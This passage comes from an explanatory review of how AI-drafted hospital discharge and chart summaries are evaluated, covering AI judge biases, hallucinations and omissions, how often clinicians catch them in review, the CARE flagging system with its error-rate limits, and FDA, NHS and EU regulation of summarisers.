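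The judges were also inconsistent. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of two discharge summaries, the judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of pairs. A hospital can detect this by running every comparison in both orders. Pakull and colleagues also conclude that the judges favoured AI-written summaries over human ones, but a tendency to choose whichever summary came first could produce much the same pattern.

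Changing the scale can have a similar effect. In tests by Borisov and colleagues, one judge gave the same summary a 6 on a seven-point scale but only a 4 on a ten-point scale, even though it identified the same faults each time.

These errors can change a hospital's decisions. When Pakull and colleagues replaced the expert panel with AI judges, 57.2% of the score categories changed, and the winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons between two summaries. The judges were mid-sized models that a hospital could run itself, and stronger commercial models might do better. But German hospitals may have to use models like these, because privacy law restricts sending patients' data to outside companies.

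### One unsupported diagnosis

Once a doctor signs an AI-written note, it becomes part of the source record for the next AI summary. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when such a note mentions a diagnosis that the record doesn't support.

The researchers took the records of 300 hospital stays and had a language model rewrite one passage in each. They then made a second version in which the same passage also raised a possible new diagnosis. In Mrs Hale's record, the addition might be a remark that a blood clot in the lung "cannot be excluded". Other models wrote a brief hospital course from each version. The researchers distorted only the records, then measured how often the distortion carried over into the summaries.

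The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The model almost always presented the diagnosis as a possibility, as the record did, so checking the summary against the record would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

Scores for the whole summary barely changed. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons using two similarity scores and three ratings by an AI judge. Only two of the comparisons showed a statistically clear change, both tiny drops in ROUGE-L.

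A judge did much better when Liu and colleagues asked it specifically whether each summary gave the added diagnosis as confirmed, possible or absent. It agreed with a clinician on 22 of 24 sampled pairs of summaries and found all ten cases in which the clinician saw the diagnosis carried over into the summary. The clinician considered only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those appeared in the summary, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

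The averages may have hidden a real effect. For diagnoses related to the main illness, the judge's accuracy rating of the main model fell by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to +0.02. Only about a quarter of the summaries repeated the diagnosis, so a fall of half a point in each of those would produce that average. The study's 191 pairs were too few to distinguish such a small change from chance. A software update could therefore introduce new errors even if a hospital's average score stays the same.

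Choosing a model by its average could make this problem worse. Of the six models that Liu and colleagues compared, the two with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the added diagnoses most often, in up to 31.2% of summaries. The model with the lowest rating repeated them least often, in at most 5.8%. Models that include more of the record may also repeat more of its mistakes, though six models are too few to establish this.

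Averages are better at detecting damage that affects many summaries. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues filled half of each record with AI-written summaries of earlier notes. The accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower than for records padded with the same amount of text copied from earlier notes.

### Testing a summary by using it

Another way to evaluate a summary is to have a person or a model use it to do a task. If the summary keeps the important information, the result should be about as good as with the full record.

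Oss Boll and colleagues made three summaries of each of 64,734 hospital admission notes: one written in a single step, a structured one that covered four topics separately, and a "distilled" one that condensed the structured version. They then trained three language models to predict from each kind of text whether the patient had heart failure. An AI judge also rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

| Text | Mean length in words | Factuality | Relevance | Prediction (AUROC) |
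| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full note | 412 | – | – | 0.938 |
| One-step summary | 262 | 3.75 | 4.19 | 0.927 |
| Structured summary | 195 | 3.70 | 3.96 | 0.921 |
| Distilled summary | 87 | 3.92 | 3.99 | 0.900 |

AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with heart failure than to one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

The distilled summaries had the best factuality score but gave the worst predictions, much as a draft that mentioned only Mrs Hale's pneumonia would be faithful but of little use. Relevance was a better guide, since the one-step summaries had the best relevance score and gave the best predictions. But the distilled summaries still scored slightly higher on relevance than the structured ones, which gave better predictions. Two clinicians who compared summaries of 18 notes tended to prefer the one-step version, though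 the sample was too small for any of their preferences to be statistically significant.

Oss Boll and colleagues emphasise that the distilled summaries kept 96% of the full notes' AUROC on average. But the share of patient pairs that the models ranked in the wrong order rose from 6.2% to 10.0%, an increase of about 60%. One of the three models accounted for more than half of the decline in AUROC, so the loss depends partly on which model makes predictions from the summary. According to the abstract, the shortest summaries are about 20 times smaller than the notes, but the reduction from 412 words to 87 is less than fivefold.

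Testing by use doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of quality, but it covers only the information the task requires. A summary of Mrs Hale's stay could support a good prediction of heart failure without mentioning her lung nodule or her penicillin allergy. To test for those, a hospital would need other tasks, such as deciding which scans to book or whether a new prescription is safe.

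## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review a draft?

Most of the error rates so far are for drafts that no clinician had corrected. Some people argue that an error matters only if it remains after the clinician's review, and that a hospital should therefore judge the signed summary.

Reviewers don't have to catch every error for this argument to hold. Suppose again that doctors leave an important fact out of 20 summaries in every 100, and an AI does so in 12. If reviewers restore the missing fact in half of those 12, six incomplete summaries remain, far fewer than the doctors' 20. But reviewers do have to find a good share of the errors, and reviewing has to take less effort than writing. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which tested draft letters to cancer patients, warns that reviewers may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust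 a computer's output and check it less carefully.

### What drafts save

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first from scratch and then by editing an AI's drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Three other physicians, who didn't know how each note had been written, rated the edited notes higher than the manual ones for completeness (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20). The time saving is probably overstated, because the physicians edited the drafts only an hour after writing up the same cases themselves. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports that editing an AI's note in an orthopaedic office took 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for writing one.

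Time savings in routine care seem modest. Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, cites a study of more than 8,500 clinicians at five health systems in which ambient scribes cut time spent in the record by 13 minutes a day, or 3%. Yesil's *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue* (2026) reports that drafted discharge summaries saved roughly three minutes each at one hospital.

Clinicians report a larger benefit in how they feel. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians at Mass General Brigham who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days with a scribe. *The augmented physician* describes a study of 263 physicians in which burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Before-and-after surveys like these can't show how much of the improvement came from the scribe,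 but both found a large drop in burnout.

In the Stanford pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 hospital physicians received drafts by email overnight and could use, edit or ignore them. TechTarget reports that the physicians had less burnout and saved a modest amount of time. According to epocrates, the researchers warned that the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving physicians more patients. More patients would also leave less time for checking drafts.

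### Few studies check what clinicians sign

A scoping review in *The Lancet Digital Health* covered 52 studies of ambient scribes published between 2023 and 2026. Only four were randomised trials, and most of the others were small pilots or observational studies. Yesil's *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (2026) reports that clinicians were consistently satisfied, but that researchers seldom audited the notes and almost never graded errors by harm in real use. The audits found substantial error rates, with omissions a recurring problem. Few studies reported room noise or microphone position, though both affect the audio the software receives.

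The reviewers also proposed a two-stage checklist called REDI-ADS. Developers would test a scribe and classify its errors before a hospital starts using it, and the hospital would then monitor safety over the long term.

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh screened 1,333 search results for work on how health services introduce scribes and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies. Medical Economics (2026) reports that they found little evidence on risks, although they describe accuracy as one of the field's main subjects. The two reviews may not conflict, since a study can ask clinicians how accurate their notes seem without checking the notes against a recording.

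To find out what review achieves, researchers have to compare each draft with the version the clinician signed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that few researchers have done this with real notes.

### Which errors reviewers remove

Review can work very well. *For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. But those reviewers were mostly looking for misheard words, which often make a sentence read oddly. A language model's errors usually come in fluent sentences, so they may be harder to notice.

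In the Seoul study, an audit of the 50 drafts found one fabricated treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but the physicians' own manual notes left out the same items 58% of the time, so Song and colleagues consider them minor. The unedited drafts scored slightly higher than the edited notes for completeness (4.34 against 4.23) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38), but the edited notes were more concise.

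Yesil's *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026) reports a randomised trial that tested review during real care in a children's emergency department. Researchers assigned 153 children to a discharge document made from standard templates or one drafted by an AI model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis included 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%).

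The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An addition can stand out because the clinician doesn't remember the event. A wrongly expanded abbreviation can be harder to notice because it replaces something that is in the record. If a note uses "MS" for mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) and the draft says "multiple sclerosis", the sentence still reads normally, and the reviewer may remember seeing "MS" in the chart.

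Twenty of the 44 errors therefore reached the final documents, even though clinicians had edited most of the drafts. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would have missed these errors. However, reviewers of the final records rated no discrepancy as seriously consequential, and families understood the AI-assisted documents as well as the others. That is reassuring, but with only 58 documents, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%.

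### Less editing can mean less checking

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days at New York University's hospitals. Each stay had two summaries of the hospital course, one written by the patient's physicians and one by Epic's tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten resident physicians edited the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They spent ten minutes reading a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary.

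The residents changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior physicians then compared the edited pairs. They rated the AI versions 3 points more complete on a scale from −10 to 10 and found no significant difference in overall quality. But the edited AI versions contained more false or confused statements. The physicians' version did better on this measure in 52 of 200 comparisons, the AI version did better in 19, and there was no difference in 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior physicians attributed many to awkward wording and events in the wrong order.

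Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI's drafts were better to begin with. That fits the completeness scores, but the residents may also have changed less because fluent text gave them less reason to check it closely. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody rated the drafts before they were edited. The tool has also changed. The models' input limits meant it had to summarize summaries, and this often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need that step.

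Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that the hospital wants users to know that AI makes errors and what kinds it makes. Knowing this may not be enough for them to catch the errors. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 90% for those whose advice was error-free. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial shows that automation bias can persist after training, but not that training has no effect.

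Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. Thirteen per cent of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher. Both studies used simulated cases, and the trial was about diagnosis, which a doctor can't check by looking up a sentence in the chart, so they are weaker evidence about summaries than the trial in the children's emergency department.

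### Half the omissions found in 11 minutes

Bedi and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch omissions when they review a summary. Their system, CARE, highlights sentences in the source record that an AI judge rates as important and probably missing from the summary. It also marks summary sentences that may lack support. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, a mix of hospital courses and conversations with doctors. For each document, the researchers randomized whether the clinician saw CARE's flags. The clinicians highlighted anything important that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. The researchers counted omissions that GPT-5 had labelled beforehand.

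| Measure | Without flags (38 reviews) | With flags (37 reviews) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions flagged by CARE or found by the clinician | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions flagged by CARE | – | 56.7% |
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Without flags, the clinicians missed half of the omissions, even though their task was to find them and they had the whole source. Two clinicians found 70% and 63%, and the third found only 20%.

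The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician did nothing about it. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Of the 79.0%, 18.7 percentage points were omissions that CARE flagged but the clinician did not highlight. Some clinicians may have seen no need to mark a sentence that was already flagged, and others may have disagreed that it mattered.

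The edited summaries are a better guide, and they don't show a benefit from the flags. When GPT-5 rechecked 70 of them, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Flagging unsupported sentences didn't clearly help either, since clinicians edited 51% of the unsupported sentences that were flagged and 58% of those that weren't.

One reason may be that most flags were false alarms when judged against GPT-5's labels. CARE showed about 25 omission flags per review, and 17.7% of them matched an omission GPT-5 had labelled. The clinicians' own highlights matched even less often, at 15.2%, so their judgments of what was important differed considerably from GPT-5's labels. The 50.4% is therefore the share of GPT-5's labelled omissions that the clinicians found, which may differ from the share they would find of the omissions that matter most to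 patients.

The three readers were also co-authors of the paper, and the flags came from an earlier version of CARE. The study had too few readers to give a reliable detection rate for clinicians in general. But its results are evidence against assuming that a summary signed by a clinician includes everything important.

### Why checking for omissions uses up the time saved

To be sure nothing is missing from the draft, a reviewer has to reread the whole record, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

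At 250 words a minute, the three minutes saved on a discharge summary are enough to read about 750 words, and the roughly 35 seconds saved in Seoul are enough for about 150. Clinicians in the CARE study spent 8.4 seconds per source sentence without flags. At that pace, the paper's multi-note hospital records, which average 359 sentences, would take 50 minutes each. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* cites an estimate that one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby Dick* (206,000 words). Reading that once at 250 words a minute would take almost 14 hours.

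Supporters of draft and review can reply that the clinician often already knows the patient. A doctor who has just finished a consultation can check a scribe's note against memory, and the physician who prescribed Mrs Hale's apixaban may notice that it is missing. This argument is strong for short visits but weaker for hospital stays, because the doctor who signs the summary may have been on duty for only part of the stay.

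Clinicians can't be relied on to catch errors in chart summaries, because they often haven't met the patient. Outpatient clinicians spend close to 80 minutes a day reviewing charts before appointments, according to *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*. A summary can cut that time only if they don't also read the chart. Nobody has to sign a chart summary, so clinicians may not review it at all. Evidence that doctors can correct a scribe's draft is therefore of little use in predicting whether they would notice an error in a chart summary.

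### How much a reader would have to find

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated one of Epic's summary tools, IP Insights, across a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool generated 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an AI detector that checks summaries fact by fact, as VeriFact does. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations.

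That is about 60 facts per summary, of which the detector flagged seven. It disagreed with physicians on about 3% of facts, so the true rate of unsupported facts would be nearer 9% if all its mistakes were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all misses. The comparison with physicians covered only five summaries, too few to narrow that range much. Even at 9%, a typical summary would contain five or six unsupported facts.

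The tool also used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so this doesn't mean that 94% of the information was lost. But a reader who checks a summary only against the notes it used will miss any fact that appears only in the others.

In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians said they were comfortable relying on the output with little verification. That seems worryingly high for a tool with several unsupported facts per summary, though Yesil Science treats it as a sign of distrust because it is less than half.

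A doctor who has checked one summary also can't assume that a regenerated version is equally sound. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

### Links to the source

Checking facts without help is slow. The clinicians who labelled statements for the VeriFact study took about 2.4 minutes per statement, or nearly two and a half hours for a summary with 60 of them. They were working to a research standard, but they probably spent much of that time searching the record.

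Linking each statement to its source removes most of the searching. Duke's Scout has such links, and New York University and Epic added them to the hospital course tool after the study by Small and colleagues. If Mrs Hale's draft had them, a doctor who clicked on the haemoglobin value would see 10.8 in the source instead of 12.8. The normal bronchoscopy would have no link, or one to an unrelated passage.

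*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for summarizing the records of patients admitted with heart failure. The system first extracts relevant passages from past notes and then writes the summary from those passages, so a reader can check a statement against a short extract instead of the whole chart.

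Some tools could go further and quote the record word for word. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears in the record without an AI judge. But a real quotation can still mislead, as when "pulmonary embolism" comes from a sentence that ends "has been ruled out". Ashoo similarly points out that an AI answer based on medical research can have a wrong conclusion even when every citation is correct.

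Links also take time to use. At ten seconds each, checking 60 of them would take ten minutes, more than three times the time saved on a discharge summary. Doctors would probably check only the statements that could do the most harm, such as doses, diagnoses and follow-up plans. Using links for these would still be much faster than searching the chart for each one.

None of this helps much with omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence to attach a link to. A doctor could follow every link in Mrs Hale's draft, correct both errors and still not learn that she takes apixaban.

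A list of expected items can help clinicians notice omissions. Verma and colleagues guide their system with "summary bundles" designed for a particular disease. If a list for patients with atrial fibrillation had a line for anticoagulants, a blank there would prompt the doctor to check. But a list covers only what its designers thought of, and one written for pneumonia would probably have no line for a nodule in the other lung.

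## Can a limit on errors replace an average score?

Clinicians miss some of the errors in a draft, and an average score can hide the worst ones. A hospital could instead set a limit on errors and use only systems that have stayed within it in tests. For example, it could require that no more than 1% of summaries contain a serious error, such as omitting an anticoagulant.

### No serious errors in 300 summaries

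Suppose physicians check 300 randomly chosen summaries against the records and find no serious errors. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the probability of 300 clean summaries is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

With *p* = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. A system that makes a serious error in 1 in 100 summaries would pass the test about 5% of the time. At higher error rates, a clean result would be less likely, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 1%. If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, that limit still allows up to about 200 summaries with a serious error.

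Dividing 3 by the number of clean summaries gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. The review time needed to prove a limit rises quickly as the limit gets stricter. The times below assume ten minutes per summary, about how long physicians took to rate one with the PDSQI-9 scale.

| Highest acceptable rate | Summaries needed, with no serious error | Physician time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
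| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |

One serious error among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. The hospital would need 473 summaries to show a rate below 1% despite that error.

The calculation also assumes that the physicians find every serious error. In the CARE reader study, clinicians without flags found only about half of the omissions. If the hospital's reviewers do no better, 300 apparently clean summaries rule out only rates above 2%.

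People who prefer averages can object that a limit applied only to AI may leave patients worse off. In the London study, a 20% limit on summaries that scored 3 or more for potential harm would have ruled out the AI, even though the clinicians' summaries did worse. This is a good reason to measure clinicians' summaries against the same limit before deciding what to do with an AI system that fails it.

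### How CARE limits missed errors

CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues published in June 2026, doesn't limit the errors in a summary. It limits the errors that go unflagged when a clinician reviews it. Setting it up and using it takes four steps:

1. GPT-5 labels the unsupported sentences and the omissions in a calibration set, which is a sample of records and AI-written summaries.
2. A cheaper judge, GPT-5 mini, rates the same sentences without seeing those labels. It rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the average is the support score. It scores source sentences in the same way for importance and for whether they are missing from the summary.
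3. Software compares the scores with GPT-5's labels and chooses thresholds that keep missed errors below a target, which was 15% in the main tests.
4. For a new patient, only the cheaper judge runs, and the clinician sees red flags on possible unsupported sentences and blue flags on possible omissions.

If the judge rated the sentence with Mrs Hale's false haemoglobin value as unsupported three times and partly supported twice, the sentence's support score would be 0.2. CARE's threshold for hospital courses was 0.6, so it would get a red flag.

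To set that threshold, CARE counts a document as a failure if it contains at least one hallucination without a flag. A higher threshold flags more sentences and leaves fewer failures. CARE picks the lowest one that satisfies this rule, where *n* is the number of calibration documents:

(failures + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.15

With 350 calibration documents, CARE can accept up to 51 failures, because (51 + 1) ÷ (350 + 1) is 0.148. The extra 1 in each sum allows for the next document, which CARE has not seen and which could also be a failure.

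Omissions have a different measure, because a long record can have dozens of them:

omission loss = omissions without a flag ÷ all omissions

The loss for a draft is the share of its omissions that CARE fails to flag. Mrs Hale's draft has two omissions, the nodule and the apixaban, so if CARE flags only the nodule, the loss is 0.5. If CARE flags 19 of 20 omissions in another patient's draft, the loss is 0.05. A draft without omissions has a loss of zero. CARE is designed to keep the average loss over all drafts at or below 0.15, with 95% confidence.

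CARE flags a source sentence only if the sentence scores high enough both for importance and for being missing from the summary, so it needs two thresholds. It has 441 possible pairs of thresholds and tests them in a fixed order, starting with those that flag the most text. For each pair, it calculates how likely a loss as low as the one observed on the calibration set would be if the true average loss were above 15%. It stops at the first pair for which this probability exceeds 5%, then uses the earlier pair that flags the fewest sentences.

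Choosing the two thresholds together kept the average loss lower. When Bedi and colleagues instead set the importance threshold first and then added the other without recalibrating, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%.

### Why CARE needs at least 19 documents

The best possible result is a loss of zero on every calibration document. No document can have a loss above 1, so if the true average were 15%, at least 15% of documents would have some loss. The probability that *n* documents all have zero loss is then at most 0.85ⁿ. This is 0.054 for 18 documents, which is too high, and 0.046 for 19, so at least 19 are needed. The calculation is the same as for the 300 clean summaries, with a limit of 15% instead of 1%. A 1% limit on omission loss would need at least 299 calibration documents.

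With fewer than 19, CARE flags the whole record. This technically keeps the loss at zero, so a limit on missed errors means little unless the developer also reports how much text the clinician has to read.

Nineteen calibration documents are also too few to make review efficient. With 25, CARE flagged an average of 99 of the roughly 115 source sentences for each hospital course. With 100, it flagged 79.

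### What the limit achieved and what it cost

Bedi and colleagues randomly split each collection into calibration and test documents 100 times and averaged the results. The first two numeric columns show the errors that CARE was designed to limit.

| Source record | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Average omission loss | Source sentences flagged | Documents with at least one unflagged omission |
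| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology findings | 5.7% | 2.0% | 26% | 3% |
| Conversation | 12.2% | 5.7% | 29% | 12% |
| Discharge summary without its hospital course | 12.5% | 10.4% | 62% | 63% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 12.8% | 9.1% | 66% | 94% |
| Research article | 6.8% | 7.4% | 72% | 56% |

Both kinds of missed error stayed within the 15% target on average in all five collections. CARE caught 83% to 95% of hallucinations while flagging only 8% to 24% of summary sentences. Withholding every doubtful summary instead would have rejected 28% to 84% of summaries, including many without a hallucination.

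Omissions require much more review. For the three longer, more compressed kinds of text, clinicians would have to review 62% to 72% of the source sentences. For a full set of hospital notes, that is about 236 sentences. Reviewing them would take 33 minutes at the pace of the clinicians who worked without flags in the reader study. Hiding repeated sentences would save about a fifth of that time.

CARE flags so much text because the judge can't distinguish omissions from other sentences very well. For hospital courses, CARE had to flag every source sentence with an importance score of at least 0.3, unless the summary fully covered it according to all five ratings.

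Even then, 56% to 94% of the long documents had at least one omission that CARE didn't flag. The 56% is for research articles, and the range for the two kinds of hospital record is 63% to 94%. These results are compatible with the 15% target, which applies to the average share of omissions missed. If a record has 30 omissions and CARE independently misses each with a probability of 9%, the chance that it misses at least one is 94% (1 − 0.91³⁰).

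The guarantee is therefore an average over documents, and it shares some weaknesses of an average score. It counts Mrs Hale's apixaban the same as any other important fact, because the researchers had no clinically validated weights for severity. It also doesn't apply separately to each group of patients. A hospital could meet the target overall while CARE misses far more in the records of intensive care patients.

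### Who decides what counts as an error

CARE's limit applies to errors as GPT-5 labels them. Bedi and colleagues checked the thresholds against two clinicians' labels for 46 documents. CARE had flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that the clinicians labelled as hallucinations (88%). For hospital courses, the average omission loss was just under 10% by either clinician's labels. For the 15 conversations, the same flags gave an average omission loss of 6.7%, within the limit, when one clinician decided what was important, and 21.0%, well above it, when the other did.

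The calibration can also fail if GPT-5 and the smaller judge miss the same errors, which is plausible because they come from the same model family. In a simulation of this, the share of multi-note summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%. A hospital can avoid this problem by having clinicians label the calibration set, although that takes their time.

The calibration set must also resemble the records the hospital will use CARE on. When Bedi and colleagues recalibrated CARE for three other summary-writing models, missed errors stayed within the target. Results were less reliable when they reused the thresholds on another kind of document without recalibrating. A hospital would therefore need to recalibrate for each kind of record, and probably after each major software update.

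### Whether the FDA regulates summarisers

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only a subset of health care AI as medical devices. Summarisers for doctors probably fall mostly outside that subset. American law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The agency issued this final guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January. To be exempt, the software must:

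1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing;
2. display, analyse or print medical information;
3. support health professionals' decisions or give them recommendations; and
4. let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, shows that the FDA's list of exempt functions includes "patient data reports and summaries (e.g., discharge papers)". The two examples under that heading are software that recommends assessments before discharge and software that gathers follow-up instructions. Neither is an AI-written account of a hospital stay, so some doubt remains about whether the exemption covers one.

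The exemption depends on what the software does and who reads the result. Software that makes recommendations to patients is a device, and software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician has too little time to check the output. In one FDA example, a program summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation. This fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its requirements if the recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one and a professional reviews and finalises the text. If the program analyses the scan itself, it remains a regulated device.

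At a March town hall recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that software built on a language model can meet the fourth condition if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Links to the source can let clinicians check what a summary includes, but not what it leaves out.

Law firms disagree about how much the January guidance changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that it keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental shift towards deregulation. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, and notes that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the same week.

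Goodman and her co-authors had already argued in 2024 that the FDA lacks clear legal authority over most summarisers. According to EHRIntelligence, they wanted the agency to clarify that some requests, such as summarising the history relevant to a patient's risk of heart failure, turn a summariser into a medical device. They also called for clinical trials before wide release and for tests that look for small but important errors. In one of their examples, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough, and the summary added "fever", which could lead a doctor to diagnose pneumonia.

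### Which official documents mention repeatability

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers measure both repeatability and reproducibility, as Shyr and colleagues note. But it covers only software that counts as a device, and it is not yet final. The FDA has put it on its B-list of guidance to finalise, and MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, the head of the agency's device centre, still plans to issue a final version. AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

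In its decision-support guidance, the FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the intended users and patients, the data behind the software and the results of clinical studies, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable. The software should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected input. These recommendations would be useful for a summariser, but they don't include running it repeatedly on the same record.

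Further rules may follow. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. It received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Under the paper's approach, risk would depend on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants the framework to exclude software that isn't legally a device, which would keep most summarisers for doctors outside it.

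British and European rules are stricter about scribes. In its April 2025 guidance, NHS England distinguishes simple transcription from generative AI that summarises a consultation, and considers the second likely to be a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't prescribe a test of repeated runs. The British rules may also change. In October 2026, American and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

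### Laxman's proposed cut-offs

Laxman is much more specific than the regulators. The proposal uses two measures from the heart attack experiment: accuracy and the variance ratio, which is higher for less predictable models. A hospital would apply the cut-offs in this order:

1. If the variance ratio is above 2.0, reject the model.
2. If accuracy is below 70%, investigate.
3. If the variance ratio is between 1.2 and 2.0, monitor the model.
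4. Otherwise, use it.

These cut-offs are easy to apply and prioritize repeatability, but they don't limit serious errors. A model could omit the same four of the 16 facts every time, including the blocked artery, and still pass with 75% accuracy.

They can also favour the less complete model. Qwen3 235B had the highest accuracy, at 95%, and left out about one fact per summary, but its variance ratio of 1.45 meant it needed further scrutiny. Four other models passed with accuracies of 83% to 92%, although a model at 83% leaves out nearly three facts per summary. The two models that Laxman rejected for their variance had accuracies of 47% to 55%, so the second cut-off would have rejected them anyway.

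Laxman studied only one patient and eight models, so he could not test whether a ratio of 2.0 separates safe systems from dangerous ones. A more direct rule would limit how often each important fact is missing, but checking it would also take many runs. Even if all 50 summaries of one record mention the blocked artery, the true omission rate for that fact could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/50)).

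### What a test report should contain

No official document described here sets a maximum error rate for clinical summaries, so hospitals have to set their own limits and ask suppliers for the evidence. An adequate test report would include:

- the model's version, the prompt, the settings, the input limit and the method for selecting notes, since a change to any of these could make the results out of date
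- how the testers chose the records, how many there were of each kind and length, and how often the system failed to produce a summary
- definitions of an unsupported statement, an omission and a serious error, written before the test
- separate counts of serious unsupported statements and serious omissions, each with the number of summaries checked and an upper confidence limit, even if the count is zero
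- the same counts for each kind and length of record
- the number of repeated runs per record, and how often each critical fact appeared in them, both with the same prompt and with reworded ones
- who the reviewers were, whether they had the full record, how well they agreed and what share of deliberately planted errors they found
- results for doctors' summaries of comparable patients, checked in the same way
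- whether the figures describe unedited drafts or the versions that clinicians signed, and how long the editing took
- for tools that flag errors, the target, the size of the calibration set, who labelled it, how much text the clinician has to review and how many documents still contain a serious error without a flag
- the limit that the hospital set before the test, and the result that would make it stop using the system

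Average ratings still belong in the report, because a summary without serious errors can be too long or too badly organised to use.

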